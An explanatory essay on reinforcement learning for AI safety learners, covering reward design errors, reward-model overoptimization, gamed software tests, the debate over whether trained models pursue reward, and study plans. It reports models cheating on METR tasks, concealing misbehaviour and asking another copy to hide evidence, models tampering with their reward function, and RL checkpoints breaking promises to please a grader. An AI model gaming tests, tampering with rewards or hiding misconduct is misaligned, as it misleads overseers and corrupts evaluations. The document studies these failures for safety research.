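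In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also point out that even Sutton and Barto, against their own advice, once added an exploration bonus to the reward.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with RL experience or training an hour to train an agent in a small grid, with water in one corner and food in another. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and on every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

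They could have used the score itself as the reward, since all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% added something, and 53% submitted rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant chose these:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

As in the lagoon example, the best policy is to stay in one place and keep collecting reward, here by drinking at the water forever, even though each number looks reasonable. Drinking earns 0.3 on most steps, while a trip for food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. Most participants (83%) ranked the situations by how good they seemed, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

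Participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is rather strict, because they were tuning for their own algorithm and not for all three. A larger experiment by Booth and colleagues is more convincing. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, and the ranking of the rewards at a gamma of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8. Someone who tunes a reward on one algorithm and then uses it to compare that algorithm with another may therefore be measuring the effect of the tuning.

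These results all come from one simple grid, and some of the participants were undergraduates. Still, if half the participants got four numbers wrong in a grid of at most 36 squares, a reward for open-ended writing is unlikely to be right the first time.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. But a policy can exploit even small errors in a reward model.

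Suppose three responses are truly worth 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. It ranks them correctly. A policy that writes the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 1.1 on both scales. Switching to a policy that always writes the middle response raises the average reward to 1.5 but lowers the average true value to 1. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves that if policies can choose at random, as language models do, this can happen with any two reward functions unless one is constant or both rank all policies in the same order.

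Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage such errors do in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human labellers. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model's score (the proxy reward) and tracked the large model's score (the true reward). The proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell.

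Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. With *best-of-n sampling*, where the model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the true reward is

R = d(α − βd)

With PPO it is

R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the true reward rises and β how strongly it bends down. For example, with PPO, an α of 1 and a β of 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20. It is back to 0, no better than before training, when the KL divergence is about 148. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000.

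Optimizing against a reward model often raises the true reward more slowly than the proxy score, then lowers it. This may have two causes. The first is that part of any high proxy score is luck. If the reward model's errors vary as much as the true reward does, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, assuming the two are independent and normally distributed. This slows progress, but the true reward still rises. The later decline probably comes from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep favouring length long after it stops helping.

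More data and larger reward models helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but exploited the proxy about as much as a smaller one. In this set-up, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this might not hold in other settings.

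They also predicted the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during training. With k equal rounds, the predicted true reward rises by βd log k. In the example above, four rounds would add about 2.5 at the old peak, more than doubling the true reward there. They didn't test this prediction, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. But it is consistent with the Pong agent's endless rallies, which appeared when all the human comparisons came from the start of training.

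*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results to DPO and its relatives. It reports that the PPO formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. Another simple curve fitted about equally well, so the exact formula may not matter much. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

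Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. The rule also implies that ten times as much data justifies increasing K by only about 2.3, the logarithm of 10. If K grows faster than that, the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

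Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human. The rule fitted closely, but for the smallest proxy model, plain log M fitted almost as well. They trained no policy, only selecting or reweighting responses a model had already written, and they used no human judgements. The advice on K is therefore a reasonable starting point for a real RLHF run, but a developer still has to check the outputs.

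In practice, developers have no true reward to plot. Lambert describes a common pattern in which a run seems to be going well because the training reward keeps climbing, while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. The responses become long and confident without becoming more helpful. Developers can score each response with several reward models and treat the scores cautiously when they differ, but work cited by Aouad and colleagues found that this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

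None of these experiments measures how far human labellers' judgements are from correct ones. Gao and colleagues treated the large model's judgements as correct, but human labellers make mistakes, like those who seemed to judge copied summaries by rules of thumb. Gao and colleagues also expected their formulas to break down once policies become capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

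### Gamed tests

A policy can game a verifiable reward too. Software tests check a program only on certain inputs, so a program that gives the right output only for those inputs can pass them all.

GRPO reinforces a gamed program as strongly as a real solution, because both get the same reward. The danger is greatest on hard problems. If the model writes a real solution once in 100 attempts and a gamed program once in 20, five of every six rewards go to gamed programs.

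Gaming also makes models harder to evaluate. METR, which tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests are more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

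| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The scoring rule for cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. If a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three, its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheated tasks are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

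These results describe a finished model, so they don't show which part of its training led to the cheating. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### What the boat race doesn't prepare a learner for

A reader who has worked through the boat race has learned to calculate what a reward favours before training, to read the outputs as well as the score, and to expect a stronger optimiser to get worse results from a bad reward. These habits are also useful for studying language models, but three things about language models will still be new to the reader.

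The boat had to find the lagoon by trial and error. If a loophole in a game requires a long and unlikely series of moves, an agent that starts from random play may never find it. But a pretrained model has been trained on a lot of code, including software tests, so it may recognise a weak test on its first attempt. A reward that was safe with one policy can therefore fail with a more knowledgeable one.

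Instructions also matter. An agent that sees only the boat game can't respond to a request to finish the race. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate measured with a single prompt may reflect the prompt more than the model. It makes sense to run the same tasks with and without a clear statement that gaming the tests is unacceptable. If the model still cheats after such a statement, it is less likely to have misunderstood the task.

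Finally, the habit may generalise. Circling in a lagoon doesn't carry over to much outside CoastRunners, but a language model uses the same weights to write code, answer questions and report on its own work. Rewarding it for gaming tests could make it more willing to cut corners or mislead people elsewhere. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol both cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. This is consistent with cheating having generalised, but the cheating and the concealment could instead have a common cause. A better experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with tests it can game and one with sound tests, and compare how they behave on unrelated work.

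A video was enough to expose the boat's behaviour because the boat had no way to hide it. For detecting misbehaviour in language models, METR partly credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. Such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, but says it could become more concerned if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

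## Whether "agents maximize reward" misleads learners

People often explain the circling boat and the gamed tests by saying that RL agents want reward. Readers can easily get this idea from the primers. Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to "maximize a numerical reward signal", and most beginners meet some version of that phrase early on. The phrase is a fine definition of the problem, but it may be wrong as a description of a trained language model. A safety researcher who applies it literally to models will expect them to tamper with their own rewards whenever they can.

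### Three readings of one phrase

The phrase can mean any of these:

- The training algorithm changes the policy in ways that tend to increase expected reward.
- The trained policy earns as much reward as any policy could.
- The trained system wants reward, and would take it even if that meant leaving the task undone.

Training can increase the reward an agent gets without making the agent pursue reward. In one well-known experiment, an agent got a reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. Training raised its reward, and it did very well on the training levels. But it had learned to run to the right, not to seek reward or coins, and when the researchers moved the coin, it still ran to the right-hand end.

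Sutton and Barto reject the second reading. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes their explanation that an agent may never reach the maximum, but is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This leaves open whether the learning algorithm or the trained network is trying. The difference rarely matters in the textbook, because the agent usually keeps learning while it acts. But developers typically freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. After that, no algorithm is working to increase reward, and only the third reading is a claim about what the model will do.

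### Reward as a multiplier

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that the third reading doesn't follow from the mathematics. In the policy gradient, the reward is a number that multiplies an update. It determines how strongly training reinforces the actions the policy just took, and the policy needn't represent it. Because "reward" has pleasant associations, Turner suggests replacing it with "cognition-updater".

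He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the decisions that led to it, such as grabbing any rubbish in view. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but training has only strengthened decisions about rubbish, so this knowledge gives it no reason to. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and then less rubbish would end up in the bin.

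Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward doesn't have to produce policies that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Training also selects for whatever goes along with high reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours "go to the red thing" just as much as "get reward".

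The policy gradient also learns only from actions that the policy tries. Suppose one action has a probability of one in a billion and a reward of 100, while every other action has a reward of about 1. In a million attempts, the chance of sampling that action even once is 0.1%. If it is never sampled, its reward never affects an update. The action's probability may still change, because the network's weights affect many actions at once, but the large reward doesn't cause the change. A program that had the full table of rewards would choose the action immediately.

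In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't plan with a model of the environment.

### Where the learner does aim at reward

Defenders of the textbook reply that it begins with bandits, and that reward is the target in a bandit problem. They are right about the row of slot machines, where the program's own rule for choosing refers to reward. The same is true of Q-learning and of a planner that uses a reward function to compare possible futures. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans to maximise reward, but doesn't think real systems resemble it.

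But the reply doesn't apply to every bandit algorithm. Sutton and Barto's gradient bandit, in the same chapter, uses reward only to scale its updates, just as Turner describes. The usual RLHF algorithms work more like the gradient bandit than like the slot-machine player.

The textbook's theorems are a stronger argument. By the policy improvement theorem, if a program knows the true value of every action under its current policy and switches to the highest-valued action in each state, the new policy is at least as good in every state. Repeating this in a finite problem leads to an optimal policy. If tampering with the reward is possible in that problem and yields more reward than anything else, the optimal policy will tamper, whether or not the program contains anything we would call a desire.

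Turner responds by questioning the assumption that the agent knows every action's value. If the theorem applied to people, he says, an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make anyone travel there. It doesn't apply because people don't have to try everything, and a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The theorem therefore works well for the cliff and the frozen lake but poorly for a model that will never sample most possible texts.

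We also can't infer from the training algorithm's name whether an agent aims to maximize reward. A model-free method such as PPO could train a network that plans internally, and those plans might or might not aim at reward.

### Whether researchers made the mistake at all

Turner quotes several RL papers as evidence that the field confuses reward with the agent's goal. According to one, the agent's job is to find a policy that maximises some long-run measure of reinforcement. Daniel Filan, commenting on *Reward is not the optimization target*, finds the quoted sentences correct on their plainest reading, because researchers design a reward function to encourage good behaviour and a learner to increase reward. They would replace a learner that failed to do this.

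Richard Ngo proposes separate names for the algorithm's optimization target and the policy's, and thinks most RL researchers would give sensible answers if someone pointed out the distinction. He compares Turner's complaint to telling evolutionary biologists that they have misunderstood evolution because people don't pursue genetic fitness. Evan Hubinger adds that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper he co-wrote, had already said explicitly that nobody knows how to make a trained system pursue a specified reward.

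I don't think these replies answer the complaint about teaching. Turner conceded that he had misread one of the papers he criticised, and that some earlier writers understood the point well. But Rohin Shah, another commenter, says he often has to explain it, mostly to people who understand it but haven't applied it to the rest of their thinking about AI safety. Turner wrote a doctoral thesis on RL theory while still believing that trained agents pursue reward. If specialists can miss the difference, a beginner given only one sentence will probably miss it too.

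RL researchers have also questioned a related idea, the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. The hypothesis concerns what a designer can express, so it could be true even if no trained system ever wanted reward. Abel and colleagues point to a proof that it holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires a ranking of any two outcomes. Someone who thinks happiness and justice can't be compared would still have to compare them to write a reward function. Another axiom excludes some goals that depend on risk, such as accepting a lower average in exchange for fewer disasters.

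Their other criticisms help explain why the confusion lasts. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. A textbook can therefore define the reward precisely, but it can't define what a trained agent is trying to achieve with equal precision.

### When a small advantage is enough

The most serious objection to Turner came from Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. He argued that if a system understands its situation well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will earn at least slightly more than a policy of trying to complete the task, because no real reward matches the task perfectly. Gradient descent should therefore gradually favour the reward-seeking policy. Another commenter added that when the reward comes from human ratings, a model can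 almost always gain a little by working out which answer the rater will like best.

A toy calculation shows how much the result depends on where the policy starts. The policy chooses between doing the task, which earns 0.90 on average, and aiming at the grader, which earns 0.93. Like the two-action policy used earlier to explain baselines, it has one score per action and a learning rate of 1.

| Initial probability of aiming at the grader | Average updates until it reaches 50% |
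|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1,800 |
| 1 in a million | About 17 million |

So an advantage of 0.03 is enough if the policy already aims at the grader occasionally. Real training differs from this calculation in many ways, and a network can generalise from one task to another, which could speed this up. But the calculation suggests that Christiano and Turner disagree mostly about what the policy does before RL begins.

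Wei Dai suggested one way such behaviour might start. Designers give the agent its reward as an input, and the agent becomes curious about the number and considers trying to raise it. If it decides against this, a small change to its weights would reverse the decision and increase its reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, replied that a policy gradient reinforces the decision to raise the number only after the agent has tried it.

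### What a pretrained model already knows

Turner has since said that he missed something important. In 2022 he was most comfortable picturing an embodied agent, such as a robot with a reward button, which would learn about rubbish long before it learned about reward. Its goals would already be in place by the time it understood the button. But pretraining exposes a language model to text about reward, RL and misbehaving AI, so it can have thoughts about reward when RL begins, and training can then reinforce them.

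He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did, partly for this reason and partly because a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward. But he denies that current models' gaming of tests proves him wrong. He divides reward hacking into *reward optimisation* and *specification gaming*. In the first, a system tries to increase its reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. In the second, it finds an unintended solution, for example by hard-coding the answers to tests. He thinks nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming. Commenting on one set of results as TurnTrout, he says the model was optimising for things like passing the tests, which isn't what he meant by optimising for reward.

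Turner's evidence on reward optimisation itself comes from an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery and then more serious misbehaviour, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the models the ability to edit their own reward function, which the models had never done in training. Anthropic reports 45 cases of tampering in 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. Turner gives a lower figure, 8 in about 33,000.

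Even the higher figure may be an overestimate. One reader who went through the samples thought the model was mostly responding as well as it could to a confusing task. The reward function always returned −10, and the model correctly identified this as suspicious.

I would still be careful about taking comfort from these numbers, because the experiment measured how often a model tampers before anyone rewards it for tampering. A rate of 0.14% is tiny for a finished product, but a million attempts would include about 1,400 cases. If tampering earned more reward, those would be plenty for a policy gradient to reinforce. Whether it does depends on how well developers protect the reward.

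Turner has published two predictions that someone could prove wrong. The first is that no published result will show a system that does all of the following after ordinary RL:

1. It chooses a higher reward signal without task completion over task completion without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
2. It does so without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximise reward.
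3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering or by deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second prediction also tests where the behaviour came from. It would fail if, for instance, someone found the same behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it is pursuing reward. When the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model aiming to do what the developer wants behaves the same way as one aiming for a high score. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either, because "to get higher reward, I should do X" may express a goal of getting reward or may be a loose way of talking about doing well.

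In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure this by changing those beliefs. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, because it might recognise a test if it were simply told in a prompt. The documents describe what different parties prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences.

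The procedure for one feature of coding style goes like this:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.
4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

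A model that always followed the grader would score 100 points, one that always followed users would score −100, and one that ignored both would score 0. It matters that the two preferences conflict, because in early trials that gave only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and wrote comprehensions.

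Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the RL run behind o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as RL went on. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents.

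A second experiment used honesty instead of style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
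| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents gave the leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader wanted honesty accounted for most of the difference. The pattern also appeared in a task about falsifying reports.

Training a model to hack its reward had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to edit the tests. The copy averaged 86 for siding with the grader on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 to 15. METR also reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked.

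This is the best evidence so far that RL can make a language model care about its grader, but it comes from a single RL run and mostly short tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The fine-tuning could also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. And the method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

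It doesn't refute Turner's prediction, either. A model that breaks its promise finishes the task and gets the reward, so it never has to choose between them. In one transcript that comes closer to that choice, a user asks for an odd number, a block of data reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and the late checkpoint gives an even number. But Højmark and colleagues say that they picked their transcripts for effect, and the model didn't touch the reward signal. The results do weaken the reassurance that many readers took from the 2022 essay, because a model that lies when it thinks the grader will approve is a problem even if it would never overwrite its reward in memory.

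### Wording for a primer

The safest wording names the thing that does the increasing.

| Wording | When it is accurate |
|---|---|
| "The algorithm changes the policy to increase expected reward." | As a description of what policy-gradient training is for, though single updates can fail |
| "The agent picks the action with the highest estimated return." | Q-learning, slot-machine bandits and planners, apart from their exploratory moves |
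| "The policy earns the maximum reward." | Small problems, after enough exploration |
| "The agent wants reward." | Only with evidence about that particular system |

For language models, a primer could say that training makes responses with above-average reward more likely, and that we need experiments to find out whether the finished model pursues the task, the grader's approval or something else. This leaves open whether a model will chase reward. Teachers can keep Sutton and Barto's sentence as the definition of a problem if they add that a trained policy is one attempt at solving it.

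## How much reinforcement learning safety work needs

People who want to evaluate finished models can start after a day or two of studying reinforcement learning, while those who want to research how training produces reward hacking probably need two or three weeks of full-time study. These estimates are judgements, as is most of the published advice. Teachers and learners report what worked for them, but no source cited below compares how much similar people learned by different routes.

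### What the training programmes teach

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a four- to five-week bootcamp in London, spends one week on RL. Participants who know the basics of neural networks can skip the first week, but ARENA expects them to attend the rest.

ARENA has expanded its RL syllabus without dropping the older parts. In *Reinforcement Learning: ARENA*, David Quarel (2023) says his lectures that June covered bandits, Markov decision processes, Sarsa and Q-learning, with some deep Q-networks and basic policy gradients. He warns readers not to trust his slides on PPO, which he didn't use. By January 2026, ARENA also covered PPO, RLHF and the fine-tuning of language models. The May and June 2026 round added material by Quarel on verifiable rewards. All of this has to fit into five days, and several participants found the RL lectures rushed. Other programmes have adopted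 the curriculum. CAMBRIA, a three-week bootcamp in New York in July 2026, based its teaching on it, according to the *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, a list of programmes.

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, asks for far less. A two-hour introduction to AI is enough background for its *Technical AI Safety* course, and it allots about three and a half hours to its unit on training safer models. Its older *AI Alignment Course*, from AI Safety Fundamentals, was meant for people interested in technical research but didn't strictly require programming or machine learning. For learners who want more, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* has resources on Q-learning, PPO and RLHF.

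Neither programme says that safety researchers can do without RL. BlueDot lets people postpone it while they learn to discuss safety methods, and ARENA requires it of people who will program those methods. But a very short introduction can mislead. A beginners' course from BlueDot Impact lists among its key takeaways that a neural network "has its reward function optimised through gradient descent", which a newcomer could take to mean that training improves the reward function rather than the network.

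### What ARENA's participants report

ARENA asks participants to rate themselves out of ten before and after the programme.

| | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RL overall | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Core definitions | 6.2 → 9.1 | 4.0 → 8.1 |
| Building a DQN agent | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |
| Building a PPO agent | 5.5 → 9.0 | 2.9 → 7.6 |
| Implementing RLHF, given a PPO program | Not reported | 4.6 → 8.5 |
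| Estimated time to learn the RL material alone | 3.0 weeks | 3.3 weeks |

Participants rated themselves much more capable after a week of RL, but nobody tested them on it. ARENA also chose its participants carefully. Its second round received 571 applications, and 26 people finished, 12 of whom had a doctorate or were working on one. The larger gains in the second round don't show that the new material helped, because that group started lower and the report includes no rating for verifiable rewards. Participants also rated themselves lower on RL overall than on any specific task, perhaps because they had discovered how much they still had to learn.

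The estimates of time saved are guesses too. One participant thought ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, and didn't think it had taught the material much faster. People who study alone can use ARENA's exercises online and join a Slack group for independent learners.

*ARENA 6.0 Capstone* (Baroni and Baker, 2025) describes a project from the September 2025 round that used RL to train Qwen3-4B on school mathematics. Baroni and Baker wanted the model to keep getting the right answers while writing reasoning that led other models to wrong ones. They fell short, and blame a lot of reward hacking, sparse rewards and having only five days. They call the project their first major exposure to RL, although the programme had already included a week on it.

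More practice with games might not have prevented the reward hacking, but it could have helped with the sparse rewards. At first, a model probably very rarely writes misleading reasoning with a correct answer. Anyone who has watched an agent fail to find a reward would think to sample the model a few hundred times before training and see how often it succeeds.

### A learner who wanted theory

Around 2023, a self-taught learner asked other people in AI safety which RL resource had the fewest problems. The learner complained that Sutton and Barto's book treats reward as what an agent is trying to get, and that other textbooks are also dated and conceptually confused. Spinning Up was more current, but too practical for someone who wanted theory.

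The first complaint is a weak reason to avoid the book, since a reader can take "maximize reward" as a definition of the problem. The complaint about Spinning Up is fairer, because it derives the policy gradient carefully but doesn't teach readers how to prove that an algorithm converges.

One reply recommended the Hugging Face course, which is even more practical. The learner then settled on reading older textbooks lightly for theory and surveys, including one from 2018, for recent deep RL. Later the learner found a better answer in Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, 159 pages of notes from an MIT class that build up from bandits to full RL, with an emphasis on exploration.

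One of their main tools is the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, which measures how hard it is to explore a problem without losing too much reward:

min_p max_M E[regret in M − c × D²(M, M̂)]

M̂ is the learner's current estimate of the environment, and p is how it randomises its choice. M is whichever possible environment would be worst for the learner. Regret is the reward it misses by not acting optimally, D² measures how much its observations would differ from what M̂ predicts, and c sets how much that difference counts.

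Suppose one of 1,000 doors may hide a prize worth 1, and the learner estimates that none does. If it opens a door at random, it will almost certainly miss the prize and learn almost nothing, so the coefficient is close to 1 unless c is very large. If one door hides a note giving the prize's location, the learner can open the door with the note first, and the coefficient falls to about 0 once c is large enough.

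This recommendation suits the person who asked, but not someone who needs to read GRPO code next week. Earlier advice had the same limitation. In about 2020, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, called Spinning Up the most useful beginners' material he had seen outside a class. Yet he had learned most of his own RL from research and other students, and often found it quickest to derive theory himself. Another researcher in that discussion wouldn't recommend anything firmly, because people might spend two months on a book and still not understand a deep RL paper. He advised trying several resources, studying one in depth, and repeating this until new papers make sense.

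### Needs by kind of work

| Kind of work | Minimum concepts | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Policy, reward, advantage, reference model, KL divergence | Find the tokens on which a base model and its RL-trained version differ most |
| Evaluations | Reward and intended task, specification gaming, seeds | Write a coding task with a weak test, and report the pass rate with and without gamed solutions |
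| Reward hacking in trained models | All of the above, plus policy gradients, baselines, GRPO, reward models and control runs | Predict whether a loophole will spread during training, then train a small model to check |
| Training environments | States and observations, endings and time limits, exploration, reward shaping | Run scripted policies through a new environment before training on it |
| Theory of agents | Markov decision processes, Bellman equations, optimal policies, exploration, off-policy learning | Prove that repeated Bellman updates converge, and find where the proof fails |

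**Interpretability.** ARENA teaches interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, the week before RL, so people can start without it. They need RL once they ask what training changed. For the exercise, the learner has the trained model write responses and, for each token, subtracts the base model's log-probability from the trained model's. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.2, the difference is log 3, or 1.1. Adding up the differences in each response and averaging the totals over many responses gives an estimate of the KL divergence. KL divergence can't be negative, so a clearly negative average means the learner has made a mistake, such as sampling from the base model.

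**Evaluations.** ARENA's participants learn to model threats, write test questions and build agents, none of which involves training a policy. They thought they could have learned this part alone in 1.3 weeks. But some wanted more help with baselines and statistical significance, and the literature on failed RL runs is a good place to find it. In the exercise, the learner has to read every passing attempt to find the ones that were gamed. If 30 of 50 attempts pass and 10 of those were gamed, the pass rate falls from 60% to 40%, with a standard error of about 7 points.

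**Reward hacking.** This work needs the most RL, because the researcher has to predict what an update will reinforce. Take the earlier example of a model that solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts and games the test in 5%. With a reward of 1 for each pass, the average reward is 0.06. If the policy keeps one score for each behaviour, as in a gradient bandit, the average update is the behaviour's probability times its advantage:

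- honest solution: 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.0094
- gamed solution: 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.047
- failure: 0.94 × (−0.06) = −0.0564

The gamed solution's score rises five times as fast, although it earns no more reward, so its lead grows. By the time nearly every attempt passes, almost all the passing attempts should use the gamed solution. A language model's results may differ from this calculation because its behaviours share weights, so the exercise includes training one. Someone who can make the prediction and explain why a training run differed from it knows enough RL to start on this work.

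**Training environments.** Older primers are particularly useful for learning to build environments, because games make it easy to see how observations, endings and rewards fit together. Before any training, the person building a new environment writes four short scripts: one that does nothing, one that acts at random, one that solves the task and one that cheats, for example by deleting the tests. The script that solves the task should earn clearly more reward than the others. If the cheating script earns as much, a better training algorithm won't fix the problem.

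**Theory of agents.** PIBBSS, which runs research programmes in AI safety, includes "Bellman Operators and Reinforcement Learning" among the topics for its 2026 residency, along with universal agents and value learning. It looks for people with a doctorate in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, or equivalent experience. The Bellman operator T takes a table of values V and returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every state. The learner should be able to show that, for any two tables,

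max |TV − TV′| ≤ γ max |V − V′|

Updating two value tables adds the same rewards to both, so the rewards cancel when we compare the tables. Neither averaging over next states nor choosing the best action can enlarge the biggest difference between the tables, so each update multiplies that difference by at most gamma. If gamma is 0.9 and the largest error is 10, the error is below 1 after 22 updates. The proof fails if gamma is 1, because nothing guarantees that the error shrinks. It can also fail with a neural network, because fitting the network to the new values may introduce errors larger than the ones the update removed.

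### Two study orders

ARENA's participants guessed that learning its RL material alone would take 3.0 to 3.3 weeks, or 120 to 130 hours at 40 hours a week. The hours below are rough estimates on a similar scale. They assume knowledge of Python, PyTorch and basic deep learning, which anyone new to them would need to learn first. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, an older guide, puts Python straight after an introduction to AI safety.

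| Classical first | Hours |
|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto, chapters 1 to 3, sections 5.5 and 6.1 to 6.5, and chapter 13 | 30 |
| Programs for the gradient bandit and the cliff | 8 |
| Spinning Up's derivation of the policy gradient, then CartPole with several seeds | 12 |
| PPO from scratch, starting with probe environments | 30 |
| Lambert's chapters on reward models, RL, reasoning and over-optimization | 20 |
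| GRPO on a small language model, with a deliberate loophole and control runs | 30 |
| **Total** | **130** |

| Language models first | Hours |
|---|---|
| The same four chapters of Lambert | 20 |
| GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO on reversing words | 15 |
| A reward with a deliberate loophole, with several seeds and control runs | 20 |
| Spinning Up's derivation of the policy gradient, then CartPole with ten seeds | 12 |
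| Sutton and Barto, chapter 3 and sections 6.1 to 6.5, and the cliff program | 13 |
| **Total** | **80** |

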